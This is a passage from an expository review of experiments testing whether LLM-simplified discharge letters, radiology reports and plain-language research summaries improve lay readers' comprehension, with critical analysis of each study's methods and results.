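Testing with real readers is slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried asking an LLM to play the patient. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works in *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*. They chose four discharge summaries of varying length and difficulty from a database of real hospital records. Each of 99 people recruited online read three of them and answered ten questions about each. Eight questions were about information, such as whether the reader knew the diagnosis, and two were about how clear or difficult the text was. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same questions in the role of patients who differed in age, sex, education and use of health care.

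All four models predicted people's answers on information more accurately than their ratings of clarity. Most of this research relies on such ratings.

The models also overestimated how easily people find information. For three of the four summaries, Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered that it could identify the fact in question, while most people said the summary didn't provide it. Ma and colleagues compared the models' answers with people's answers but didn't check either against the text, so Sonnet 4.5 may often have been right. Even then, a model used in place of readers will overrate a text if it finds information that they miss.

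Sonnet 4.5 erred in the opposite direction on clarity. When it played someone with less education, it gave lower ratings than the less educated participants did. Their most common answer for three of the four summaries was the top rating, "very clear". Someone using the model to test a leaflet could therefore conclude that patients would find the facts but think the leaflet was unclear, when the real risk was that they would miss the facts and think it was clear.

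The models' answers also varied too little. For one long, difficult summary, 23% of people's answers to the clarity questions were C or D, the less favourable options. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never chose those options in a follow-up test. The simulation therefore missed the readers who struggle, and they are the ones a hospital most needs to hear from when it tests a document.

As simulated readers, Opus 4.6 matched people's most common answer 83% of the time on questions about whether information was available, while Sonnet 4.5 matched it only 24% of the time. The human comparison is also limited because 59 of the 99 participants were under 35, while the median age of patients in the New York study was 65. Ma and colleagues recommend using simulated readers for early screening, alongside tests with people.

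### What these measures can establish

A readability score can show that a text still has long words and sentences after a model was supposed to shorten them. Researchers used these scores to find that GPT-3.5 had made the hand clinic letters harder to read. Ratings show whether people would rather receive the new version and whether they feel able to cope with it.

Of these measures, only clinicians' checks compare the content of the two texts, and small studies provide little information about rare errors. Cork and Hopcroft found no lost or invented information in their 23 letters. If letters had clinically significant errors at the 0.9% rate found in the radiology studies, a sample of 23 would contain none about 81% of the time.

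The invented example from earlier, "The scan found a small spot on your lung, which is harmless", has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 1.9 and would do well on almost every measure here, even though it doesn't mention a second scan. To notice the omission, someone would have to compare the sentence with the original or ask the patient whether they might need another scan.

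## AI-simplified text compared with the clinician's original

Several research groups have given some people the clinician's text and others an LLM's version, or given each person some of both, and asked everyone the same questions. Alabed and colleagues recommend this kind of test for simplified radiology reports. In each of eight experiments published in 2025 and 2026, readers scored higher on average with the simplified text, by between about two and thirty percentage points. All the readers were reading about a stranger or an invented patient. Trials in which patients read their own reports are separate evidence.

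### Large gains on hospital documents

Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*, recruited patients through the Duke University health system's portal between December 2023 and February 2024. They had GPT-4 rewrite four discharge summaries, for heart failure, pneumonia, stroke and ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Each patient read two originals and two rewritten versions, and after each one answered four multiple-choice questions about why the hospitalized person was admitted, what happened in hospital, which medicine the person should now take, and why the person needed to see a specialist.

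With the simplified text, patients' average score on the questions rose from 1.9 to 3.1 out of 4, and their reading time fell from 324 seconds to 158. Their ratings of their own understanding rose much less, from 12.6 to 14.9 out of 16. With the originals, they rated their understanding at 79% of the maximum on average but answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

According to their slides on the experiment, Kumar and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write "a detailed summary" for a patient with low health literacy. That is closer to summarising than to simplifying, and the halved reading time suggests that the new versions were much shorter. The questions covered four things that almost any summary for a patient would keep, so readers would have lost no marks if GPT-4 had cut a conditional instruction, such as when to raise a dose.

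Of the 1,039 people who enrolled, 553 finished. Those who dropped out were disproportionately Black and without a bachelor's degree, according to 2 Minute Medicine, a digest of medical research. This does little to undermine the comparison, because each remaining patient read both kinds of text. But it is unclear how much the simplified versions would help people who give up on a long survey, who may resemble those who give up on a long discharge summary.

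A smaller experiment in Germany used almost the same design. In *Improving Doctor-Patient Communication Using Large Language Models*, a preprint from October 2025, Böffel, Soyka and colleagues tested 63 young adults from a university population between August and October 2024. Neurologists wrote four fictional notes, on conditions such as stroke and meningitis, and GPT-4 translated them into lay language. Readers scored higher on the translated notes, but the preprint's abstract has a placeholder instead of the effect size. Average reading time didn't change, unlike in the Duke experiment, which is consistent with GPT-4 having shortened the Duke summaries.

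Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, compared five kinds of document. Between January and June 2025, 576 patients of a mouth, jaw and face surgery department in Mainz, Germany, took part in an online survey, and 439 of them finished the questions. Each saw one document, either the original or a version that ChatGPT 4.0 had written in autumn 2024. These are the shares of multiple-choice questions they answered correctly:

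| Document | Original | Simplified | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 61.8% | 88.7% | 26.9 |
| MRI report | 53.7% | 80.3% | 26.6 |
| CT report | 68.8% | 87.9% | 19.1 |
| Operation report | 75.2% | 92.9% | 17.7 |
| Pathology report | 51.3% | 61.2% | 9.9 |
| Average | 62.2% | 82.2% | 20.0 |

Only the pathology gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.067). Its rough 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of one point to a gain of 21, so the true benefit could be zero or as large as the one for the CT report. Stephan and colleagues suggest that pathology reports depend on abstract diagnostic categories that are hard to put into lay terms. That is plausible, but the experiment had only one report of each kind, and the pathology report may have come with harder questions.

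The significance tests also treated every answer as coming from a different person. The 188 answers about the simplified MRI report, for example, came from 47 readers. Answers from one person tend to be correlated, so the true uncertainty is greater than the tests assumed. Gains of 18 to 27 points would probably remain significant in an analysis that accounted for this, while the pathology result would look even weaker.

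The Mainz researchers used ChatGPT to generate ten simplified versions of each document, compared them with a checklist of the original's content, and gave readers one that kept everything. They found no missing information in any of the 50 versions, although independent experts didn't check the meaning of each one. The result therefore applies to simplified text that someone has already checked for omissions. The survey also didn't record education, so it's unclear whether the readers were typical patients.

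*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments run in Turin with the 2023 version of GPT-4. Both compared an invented letter about a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, with GPT-4's unedited version of it. The two letters' readability scores hardly differed. In the first experiment, 341 adults recruited through social media had a median comprehension score of 4 out of 5 with GPT-4's letter and 2 with the original. In the second, 791 medical and nursing students had medians of 4 and 3 out of 6. After adjustment for differences between the readers, the gains with GPT-4's letter were 1.38 points for the general public and 0.92 for the students.

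The software assigned letters by whether a reader's age was odd or even, which isn't random. In a broad sample, people aged 41 and 42 should differ very little, though the GPT-4 group did include more people with a health care background. This method is riskier among students, because age tends to rise with year of study and third-year students scored higher than first-years. Bert and colleagues found no significant differences between the student groups at the start and adjusted for year of study, so the allocation probably didn't produce the result.

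The marking is more worrying, because some questions were open-ended and the markers were not blinded, so they could have known which letter a reader had seen. Bert and colleagues also had no comprehension scores for about a quarter of the people in the general sample. In the worst case, if every missing reader of GPT-4's letter had scored 0 and every missing reader of the original had scored 5, the gain would become a loss of 0.17 points. That case is close to impossible, since the typical reader of the original scored 2.

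### Smaller gains in two large online experiments

Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, ran a much larger experiment at Google. They aimed to simplify text while losing as little content as possible. One Gemini model rewrote short texts, others scored the results for readability and for lost, added or distorted claims, and another revised the prompt. After 824 rounds, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model built for speed, wrote the simplified texts used in the experiment.

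Paid survey participants read short texts on one of six subjects, outside any field they had studied. Each text came with two five-option questions, so guessing would give 20% correct. The researchers wrote the questions before seeing Gemini's simplified versions, which kept them from favouring whatever Gemini had made clear. Readers answered 44.3% of the questions correctly with the original text and 48.2% with the simplified text, a gain of 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was 14.6 points (8.7 to 20.6) for excerpts from biomedical papers in PubMed.

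The paper reports 4,563 participants, but its counts by subject add up to 4,813, perhaps because some people took part twice. The main result, a 3.9-point advantage for the simplified text, compares only two of the six groups, or roughly 1,600 readers. The biomedical part of that comparison covers about 260 readers, five texts and ten questions. Other groups, who had to answer without looking back at the text, scored up to nine points lower, but the advantage of the simplified text stayed at about four points.

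Guidroz and colleagues also report gains of 5.5 points for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. For the average across all six subjects to be 3.9, scores in the other two, biology and literature, must have fallen by about two points on average. A fall that small may well be chance, but the simplified texts significantly raised readers' confidence in their answers in both subjects without improving their accuracy.

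The largest gain, 38 points, was on a question about what happens to the lungs in a disease that combines lung scarring with emphysema, which damages the air sacs. Gemini had changed "gas exchange is impaired" to "the lungs cannot exchange gases properly", which is easier to read and just as accurate. In the same passage, it had also changed "increasingly recognized" to "becoming more common", and "a lack of specific treatment options" to "limited treatment options". Doctors can recognise a disease more often without more people having it, and "limited" might give a patient some hope that the original didn't offer. The question covered neither phrase, so the gain doesn't reflect these changes in meaning.

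The other large online experiment found the smallest gain. Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, randomly assigned 803 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to read either a real brain MRI report or a version simplified by ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking. The prompt was one a patient might type: "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?" Readers of the original scored 5.61 out of 7 on a quiz, and readers of the simplified report scored 5.78. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but only because the groups were large. Its standardised size, the difference divided by the typical spread in readers' scores, was about 0.12, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small.

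These readers had little trouble with the original, and 92% reported a degree. Only 27% reached the "adequate" level on a standard reading test of health literacy, which is strange for such an educated group. Some may have misreported their education, and others may have rushed through a survey that paid 25 cents. Careless answers would make any real difference between the two reports look smaller.

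Alarifi and colleagues also asked how worried the report made people feel. On a scale from 1 to 5, anxiety averaged 3.24 with the simplified report and 3.23 with the original, so the clearer wording made almost no difference. The researchers put more weight on the finding that people who understood the report better were slightly more anxious (r = 0.18), as were people with higher health literacy (r = 0.28). They call this a "paradox of clarity" and suggest that jargon may keep patients from worrying.

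The evidence that clearer text raises anxiety is thin. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation in anxiety, and it comes from comparing different kinds of people. The randomized comparison tested the question directly and found no effect. It wasn't a strong test, though, because the simplified report improved understanding so little that any resulting effect on anxiety would have been tiny, and because participants were reading about someone else's scan. A survey with hypothetical cases at the University of California, San Francisco, suggested that AI summaries lead to less worry, according to *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America.

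### The five points GPT-4 left out in Tübingen

The Tübingen experiment with 48 patient actors was small, but it gives the most detailed account of what readers took from a letter. Holderried and colleagues used three letters, about high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and diabetic kidney disease. For each letter, four physicians listed 24 points that a patient would need to know to stay safe at home. Two clinicians, who did not know which version each actor had read, graded whether the actors' answers reported each point fully, partly or not at all. Their grades agreed almost perfectly.

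| Grade | Original letter | GPT-4 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully reported | 413 (38.5%) | 490 (45.7%) |
| Partly reported | 287 (26.7%) | 322 (30.0%) |
| Not reported | 373 (34.8%) | 261 (24.3%) |
| Total | 1,073 | 1,073 |

Medication accounts for 41 of the 77 extra fully reported points. The original letter listed the medicines in a condensed table, whereas GPT-4's letter described what had changed and the purpose of each drug (metformin and empagliflozin, for example, help to control blood sugar). The improvement therefore came partly from explanation, not only from plainer words.

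For points about preventing complications, the share that actors missed completely fell from 51% to 37% with GPT-4's letter, but the share they reported in full rose only from 27% to 30%. Most of the improvement was in partial answers, so the letter made more actors aware of a risk without enabling many of them to explain it properly. An actor might, for example, mention low blood sugar but not connect trembling with the need to eat something. For points about lifestyle and managing the disease, the share missed completely barely changed, from 30% to 29%.

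The actors did better on points they only had to find than on points they had to understand, whichever letter they read. With GPT-4's letter, they fully reported 51.0% of the points they had to find and 40.2% of those they had to understand.

All these figures exclude the five points, out of 72, that GPT-4 dropped from its letters, and this matters for the headline result. With 48 actors and 24 points each, there should have been 1,152 grades for each version, and the exclusion removed 79 of them. A patient who has only GPT-4's letter can't learn something that isn't in it, so the fair grade for those 79 is "not reported":

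490 ÷ 1,152 = 42.5%, not 45.7%

If the original letter's rate of 38.5% also held for the five excluded points, the gain in fully reported points would shrink from about 7 percentage points to about 4, and the fall in completely missed points would shrink from 10.4 percentage points to 5.3.

This calculation depends on how well the actors reported those five points from the original, which is unknown. If they reported none of them, the original's rate would be 413 ÷ 1,152, or 35.9%, and the gain would be 6.7 percentage points. If they all reported all five in full, the original's rate would be 42.7% and the gain would disappear. Holderried and colleagues reran their analysis with all 72 points and report that the overall pattern stayed the same, which makes the second case unlikely. A gain of about four percentage points would fit their statement.

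The 7-point figure is a reasonable estimate of how much clearer GPT-4 made the content it kept. For a hospital that plans to replace the original letter with the new one, 4 points is the better estimate, because its patients wouldn't know about the missing content either. A hospital that sends both could expect a gain between the two, depending on how many patients also read the original.

### Why the gains differ so much

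This table puts all the results on the same scale, as a percentage of the maximum score.

| Experiment | Model and time of test | Readers compared | Score with original | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023–24 | 553 US patients | 48% | 30 |
| Bert and colleagues, public | GPT-4, 2023 | 341 Italian adults | Median 2 of 5 | 30 |
| Stephan and colleagues | ChatGPT 4.0, 2025 | 439 German patients | 62% | 20 |
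| Bert and colleagues, students | GPT-4, 2023 | 791 health care students | Median 3 of 6 | 15 |
| Holderried and colleagues | GPT-4, 2024 | 48 patient actors | 38% | 7, or about 4 with the omitted points |
| Guidroz and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash, published 2025 | About 1,600 paid readers | 44% | 4 (15 for biomedical texts) |
| Alarifi and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, published 2026 | 803 paid readers | 80% | 2 |

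The newest model is at the bottom and the oldest is near the top, but we can infer very little about the models from this order, because the documents, readers and questions all differed.

The gains varied partly because some originals left more room for improvement than others. Readers of the original brain MRI report already scored 80%, so simplifying it could have added at most 20 points. In Turin, the only item on which neither group of readers improved was the date of the follow-up appointment, probably because both letters stated it plainly. Guidroz and colleagues likewise found that scores tended to rise most on questions that readers of the original answered poorly, which included many of the biomedical questions.

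Room for improvement can't fully explain why simplification helped more in some studies than in others. Readers of the original operation report in Mainz scored 75%, and simplification still cut wrong answers by 71%, compared with 12% in the brain MRI trial. Google's readers scored only 44% on the originals but gained little outside the biomedical texts. Rewording helps only if the wording was the obstacle, as cognitive load theory would predict. A biomedical abstract is full of terms that a short definition can explain, but English literature is often difficult for other reasons, and a bored reader will do badly on any text.

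Shortening probably also contributes to the gains, though none of the experiments isolated its effect. Kumar and colleagues asked for a summary, and their patients read it in half the time. Guidroz and colleagues wanted to keep every claim, and their simplified passages were often longer than the originals because they explained terms. Answers are easier to find in a shorter text, as long as they weren't cut. The larger gains may therefore partly reflect more cutting, and a quiz on the main points would not detect the lost information.

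The results also depend on the type of question. The Duke patients had to recognise the right answer to four basic questions, while the Tübingen actors had to give 24 pieces of information per letter in their own words and got full credit only for complete answers. If partial answers also counted, the Tübingen gain would be 10 points instead of 7. Google's researchers tried open questions in a pilot but abandoned them because paid readers wrote too little. Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem, but they can't reveal a misunderstanthat isn't among the options.

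Differences in readers' effort probably explain some of the gap too. The two online experiments with paid readers are at the bottom of the table. Paid survey-takers have less reason to work through a hard text, or to read an easy one carefully, than hospital patients who agree to help with research. Guidroz and colleagues say the same about their own sample and expect that it lowered scores in every group. Real patients have more at stake than any of these readers, but they are also often ill, tired or frightened.

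Readers' education explains less of the difference in gains between experiments than one might expect. The brain MRI trial had very educated readers and found a tiny gain, but the Duke patients gained 30 points even though about 71% of them had at least a bachelor's degree. The Duke originals were whole discharge summaries, which are probably much harder for an educated layperson than one scan report with a few findings.

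### Which readers gained most

Within experiments, results differ most clearly between people with and without medical knowledge. In Turin's general sample, readers with no health care background had a median score of 1 out of 5 with the original letter and 3.5 with GPT-4's. Readers who worked, studied or had worked in health care scored 3 and 4. The adjusted gains were 1.67 points for the first group and 0.46 for the second. Lay readers of GPT-4's letter did at least as well as readers of the original who had a health care background. Medical and nursing students also gained, which suggests that the original letter was badly organised as well as full of jargon.

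In the Duke experiment, patients who rated their own health knowledge low gained more from GPT-4's versions. Black patients scored an average of 0.63 points lower than White patients with similar health literacy on the original summaries, and 0.22 points lower on GPT-4's versions. Part of this narrowing could come from the quiz's four-point maximum, since a patient who already scores 3 can gain only one point. The patients who dropped out were disproportionately Black and less educated, so the estimate applies to those who stayed in the study.

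2 Minute Medicine reports that Hispanic patients also gained more, but they made up only 2% of the Duke sample, about 11 people, which is too few to support any conclusion.

The Turin results also suggest that simplification may help graduates more than people with less education. Among readers of the original letter, education made no significant difference to scores, and most people did badly. Among readers of GPT-4's letter, people with a university degree scored higher than those who had left school after middle school. The original may have been too hard for almost everyone without medical training, and GPT-4's version easy enough for graduates but not for everybody else. This is uncertain because Bert and colleagues analysed the two groups of readers separately and didn't test whether the effect of education differed significantly between them. If this explanation is right, a simplified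 letter could raise the average score and still widen the gap between graduates and people who left school early.

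## AI summaries compared with plain-language summaries written by people

Most of those experiments compared the LLM's version with a text that a specialist had written for other specialists. The LLMs lose most of their advantage when compared with plain-language summaries, which people write for readers without medical training. Many journals now ask for such a summary with each research paper, and Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews the evidence on treatments, requires one with every review.

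### An early win for GPT-4

PNAS, a general science journal, has authors write an abstract and a separate "significance statement" for readers outside their field. Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*, compared the two in 34,584 papers and found the statements barely easier to read. On Flesch Reading Ease, where higher scores mean easier text and anything below 30 suits only advanced readers, the abstracts averaged 12.5 and the statements 13.0. He then had GPT-4 write new statements from 800 of the abstracts, with instructions based on the journal's own. GPT-4's statements used more everyday words and averaged 17.6, which is still very hard to read, compared with 12.9 for the authors' statements on the same papers.

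In *Generative AI simplifies science communication, boosts public trust in scientists*, Dolan (2025) reports that 250 people read summaries from 20 pairs of texts and answered a multiple-choice question after each. They answered more accurately after reading GPT-4's versions and described the research in more detail in their own words.

This doesn't show that GPT-4 writes better for the public than people do. The journal asks for a text that an "undergraduate-educated scientist" in another field can follow, so its authors weren't writing for the public. The papers also covered all of science, not just health.

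### Where people wrote the better summary

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, compared plain-language summaries by GPT-4 with ones written by people. They took 50 biomedical journal abstracts that each had a published plain-language summary, and had GPT-4 write six more for each, using a different prompt each time. Four prompts each stressed one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the abstract), one asked for all four, and one asked for none in particular. The readers were 150 Mechanical Turk workers in the US without medical training. After each summary, they answered three multiple-choice questions about why the researchers did the study, how they did it and what they found.

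Readers answered significantly more questions correctly with the human summaries, but their ratings barely reflected this difference. They rated none of GPT-4's six versions significantly higher than the human one on any quality, and only one significantly lower, on whether it gave enough background. All six scored as easier to read than the human one on three readability formulas, but the version GPT-4 wrote with instructions to be simple got the lowest ratings for simplicity. What readers could write down from memory after the summary was removed didn't differ significantly between versions, although the paper's discussion implies that it did.

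Scores were low overall, at about 54% correct across all seven versions, calculated from the counts Guo and colleagues give for each level of self-reported familiarity with the topic. People new to the topic got 52%, people somewhat familiar with it got 62%, and self-described experts got 24%. Guo and colleagues suspect the experts were overconfident. Careless clicking seems at least as likely, since 24% is about what guessing on a four-option question would give, and the researchers had already screened out anyone with medical training.

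They also built a stricter dataset, which kept only answers from people who passed an attention question and whose completion time fell in the middle half. This left 459 of 1,346 responses. The time rule alone removes half, so roughly a third of the remaining responses must have come from people who failed the attention question. The comparison between human and GPT-4 summaries uses the full, noisier dataset. Careless answers tend to shrink differences, so the human advantage is probably real, but its measured size is hard to trust.

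Guo and colleagues couldn't tell which features of the human summaries helped. There are at least three candidates:

- GPT-4 worked only from the abstract, while whoever wrote the published summary could draw on the whole paper.
- The human summaries were shorter on average.
- Another LLM, Llama 3, drafted the questions. The paper doesn't specify which text it drafted them from, and if it used the human summaries, they had a head start.

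Background explanation may also help readers understand a summary. Readers rated whether each summary added the background they needed, and in the stricter dataset a rating one standard deviation higher went with a quiz score about 4.5 percentage points higher. Guo and colleagues treat this as evidence that added explanation helps lay readers, which would fit the Tübingen experiment, where much of the gain came from GPT-4 explaining what each medicine was for. But readers gave this rating after the quiz, and those who had understood a summary may well have credited it with good explanations. Higher scores on the other four ratings also went with quiz scores 3.7 to 4.8 points higher, so background doesn't stand out much.

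Developers rarely have readers to test summaries on, so they rely on automated metrics. Guo and colleagues tested whether ten of these metrics predict comprehension. One of the best known, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text. In the stricter dataset, readers scored 0.1 points lower on the quiz for each standard deviation increase in a summary's ROUGE score, which is effectively no relationship. For SARI, a metric designed for simplification, they scored 1.6 points lower, which could also be chance. Only QAEval predicted comprehension, with readers scoring 3.9 points higher for each standard deviation. It generates questions from the reference text and checks whether software can find the answers in the summary, so it is close to being a quiz itself. In the full dataset, five of the ten metrics predicted comprehension, none by more than four points.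 ROUGE would therefore be almost no help in choosing between two prompts based on which summary patients will understand.

### Ties with Cochrane's summaries

Cochrane gives its authors detailed guidance on writing for the public, but the summaries they produce are uneven. Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan (2025) note in *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries* that Cochrane's summaries often require more reading skill than the general population has.

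*ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) reports a Danish trial from December 2024 in which 11 laypeople and two members of a Cochrane editorial group rated summaries of 18 reviews without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT-4o's summaries got a median readability score of 10 out of 10, against 8 for the published ones, and assessors would have submitted 64% of them, against 36%. The two editors also judged that ChatGPT-4o's summaries described the limits of the evidence well enough in 64% of their ratings, against 36% for the human summaries. Cochrane's published summaries seem often to leave out how uncertain a finding is. However, the editors were co-authors of the trial, and it did not test whether readers understood the summaries. Guo's readers had also been satisfied with GPT-4's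 summaries.

In September 2025, Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026) quizzed readers for *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*. They randomly assigned people from an online panel to read either three published Cochrane summaries or three that experts had produced with ChatGPT from the same reviews, and 453 people completed the trial. Readers of the ChatGPT-assisted summaries got 88.9% of the questions right, and readers of the human ones got 89.0%. It was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether the ChatGPT-assisted summaries were worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, here 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.9 to 2.0 points, so a difference of even three points looks unlikely.

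The quiz was also broader than most. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Which works better* (2025), each summary came with ten questions, including ones on unwanted effects, how much evidence there was, how strong it was and how up to date it was. Readers would have lost marks if their summary left out the uncertainty.

Two features of the trial limit what the tie shows. First, ChatGPT didn't write the summaries alone. Under the registered procedure, it drafted each one from the whole Cochrane review, experts revised the draft in up to three rounds, and a patient or public representative then checked the result. The experts corrected numerical errors before any reader saw the text. So the trial compared two kinds of expert work, one of which started from an AI draft, and it can't show how the raw drafts would have done. Second, 89% leaves little room for either version to do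 better. The researchers accepted only people who rated their English reading at 7 out of 10 or higher, and planned to exclude anyone who spent under ten minutes on a summary. If one version was harder for weaker or hastier readers to understand, this trial would probably have missed it.

Readers couldn't tell ChatGPT-assisted summaries from ones written by people. Of those who read the ChatGPT-assisted summaries, 56.3% thought AI had been involved, as did 55.4% of those who read the human-written ones.

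Only one comparison of this kind involved patients. Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers in Split, Croatia, randomly assigned 133 people with non-metastatic breast cancer to read either Cochrane's Croatian summaries or summaries that ChatGPT-4o had written in Croatian. Both sets covered psychological support and exercise during adjuvant therapy, the treatment that follows surgery to keep the cancer from returning. Across the two subjects together, the researchers found no significant difference in the main outcome, how strongly patients intended to try what they had read about, or in comprehension, trust, clarity or confidence in the decision.

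In a trial this small, "no significant difference" could just mean there were too few patients to detect one. The Split researchers therefore ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin in either direction. The tests supported equivalence for comprehension, intention, trust and clarity, but not for confidence. However, the researchers added these tests after the trial, and a margin chosen then is less convincing than one fixed beforehand.

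The effect of the ChatGPT version on comprehension, intention and confidence depended on the subject, which the overall averages don't show. Patients who read its summary on psychological support were significantly more confident in their decision than those who read Cochrane's. Because each subject had only one pair of texts, the effect of the subject can't be separated from that of the texts, and Cochrane's summary on psychological support may just have been weak.

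### A chatbot first, then a summary

The one clear improvement over summaries written for the public came when readers also questioned a chatbot. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, had 50 lay readers in the US read three of Cochrane's expert-written summaries. For three other reviews, the same people first asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions about the abstract, then read a summary that an LLM had written from the abstract and their conversation. Comprehension averaged 9.83 points with the chatbot and LLM summary, compared with 9.03 for the expert summaries (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.21 to 1.39). The researchers chose comprehension questions that readers could answer from the summary alone, so the expert versions were at no disadvantage there.

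With the chatbot, 27 people scored higher, 13 scored lower and 10 scored the same. Eight of the 13 declines were a single point. In some of the other five, the conversation had introduced speculation or drawn the reader away from the main finding. Readers rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities they were asked about, but their ratings were almost unrelated to how well they understood (the correlations were 0.08 or smaller).

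Everyone read the expert summaries first. Chan and colleagues chose this order because practice with a chatbot might have improved people's later reading, but readers therefore had three rounds of practice on similar quizzes before they used the chatbot. They reply that scores didn't climb steadily within either half of the study and jumped by 0.70 points when readers switched to the chatbot. This pattern is evidence against gradual learning but doesn't rule it out. Having half the readers start with the chatbot would have settled the question.

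Even if the gain is real, it is unclear how much of it came from the summary. Asking three questions takes time and makes people work out what they don't know, and the answers teach them some of the material before they open the summary. A nurse who took questions before handing over a leaflet might get the same result. No group chatted without getting a personalised summary, and none read an ordinary GPT-5.2 summary without chatting, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the chat from that of the personalised summary.

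Chan and colleagues looked at the risks in a separate test without readers. Five LLMs wrote summaries for the participants, either with no personal information or with information about the person, such as their survey answers. GPT-5.2 gave these results:

| Information about the reader | Readers' own questions the summary covered | Simplified claims the abstract supported | Added explanations that research passages confirmed |
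|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 97.6% | 64% |
| Survey answers as a list | 56% | 95.2% | 51% |
| Survey answers as a first-person story | 56% | 92.3% | 49% |

Personalised summaries covered more of what people wanted to know, but the share of unsupported claims rose from 2.4% to 4.8% or 7.7%. The last column probably looks worse than it should, because the check used only five passages per explanation, and a correct explanation can fail if none of them mentions it. The drop between rows is therefore better evidence than the values themselves.

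The paper also warns that personalised summaries can reinforce users' biases by introducing or strengthening prejudiced framing of a protected group. This happened mainly with small open models that received the first-person story. Qwen3-4B did it most often, in 6.5% of its summaries. GPT-5.2, the model behind the chatbot, did it in none of its summaries, but it was also the judge.

### Where the benefit comes from

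The comparisons line up fairly well by how hard the human writer had tried to reach a lay reader.

| Comparison | LLM's text | Human text | Who understood more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markowitz | GPT-4 | Statements for scientists in other fields | Readers of GPT-4 |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4, from the abstract only | Journals' lay summaries | Readers of the human text |
| Devane and colleagues | ChatGPT drafts that experts revised | Cochrane summaries | Neither |
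| Split trial | ChatGPT-4o | Cochrane summaries in Croatian | Neither overall |
| Chan and colleagues | Chat with GPT-5.2, then a personalised summary | Cochrane summaries | Users of the chatbot |

LLM versions raised scores by up to 30 points compared with clinicians' documents, and *AI summaries clarify lung screening results* also reports an improvement, among 1,815 US adults who read lung screening results. LLMs seem to improve less on lay summaries written by people, most likely because much of the benefit comes from having a lay version at all. Writing one means deciding what an outsider needs to know, defining the terms and putting the main point where people will see it, and both an LLM and a person who makes the effort can do this competently. In Google's experiment, simplified excerpts from biomedical papers beat the originals by about 15 points, so research writing can be made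 easier to understand, but good lay summaries already seem to achieve most of that gain.

Another possible explanation is that the documents differ. A Cochrane summary answers one question about an average patient, while a discharge letter contains a dozen facts and instructions about one person, in shorthand. LLMs could be better than people at unpacking shorthand but no better at explaining research. To test this, a study would need to compare patients who read the original letter, an LLM's version, or a version rewritten for them by a doctor or nurse. None of the quiz experiments on letters and scan reports included a group that read a version rewritten by a doctor or nurse.

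For hospitals, the relevant comparison is between the LLM's version and the original letter, because almost no patient gets a letter that a clinician has rewritten in plain language. If the LLM's version is accurate and easier to understand than the original, patients benefit. Cochrane and journals already have people writing lay summaries, so if readers understand LLM summaries equally well, the case for using LLMs there depends on saving time. Devane and colleagues say that nobody has yet properly measured whether drafting with ChatGPT and then checking the draft is faster than writing the summary by hand.

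## Trials with patients reading their own records

Patients who read their own results already know why they had the scan and perhaps what the last one showed, which should make the text easier for them than for the volunteers in the quiz experiments. But they may also be frightened. Few researchers have studied such patients, and fewer have compared a group that got the simplified text with one that didn't.

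In a small early trial, Berigan, Short and colleagues (2024) divided 99 patients among four groups of about 25 to test summaries of radiology reports (*The Impact of Large Language Model-Generated Radiology Report Summaries on Patient Comprehension*). Some of the patients got LLM-written summaries, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie (*Large language models help patients understand radiology reports*). This trial is probably the source of the modest 0.66-point gain with Google's Bard in the meta-analysis by Alabed and colleagues.

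### Cancer patients in Munich

The Munich trial, which produced the passage about fluid around the heart, was larger and found a much bigger difference. Prucker and colleagues (2025), in *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification*, enrolled 200 adults with cancer, with an average age of 64, who were having a routine CT scan to check how their disease had changed. In April and May 2025, they assigned patients alternately to the standard report or a version simplified by Llama 3.3 70B. The model ran on the hospital's own computers, and a radiologist had to review each simplified report.

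Median reading time fell from seven minutes to two. The patients also rated the reports, and the Technical University of Munich gives these shares of favourable ratings:

| Patients who found the report | Standard report | Simplified report |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 17% | 81% |
| Easy to understand | 9% | 80% |
| Helpful | 29% | 82% |
| Informative | 27% | 82% |

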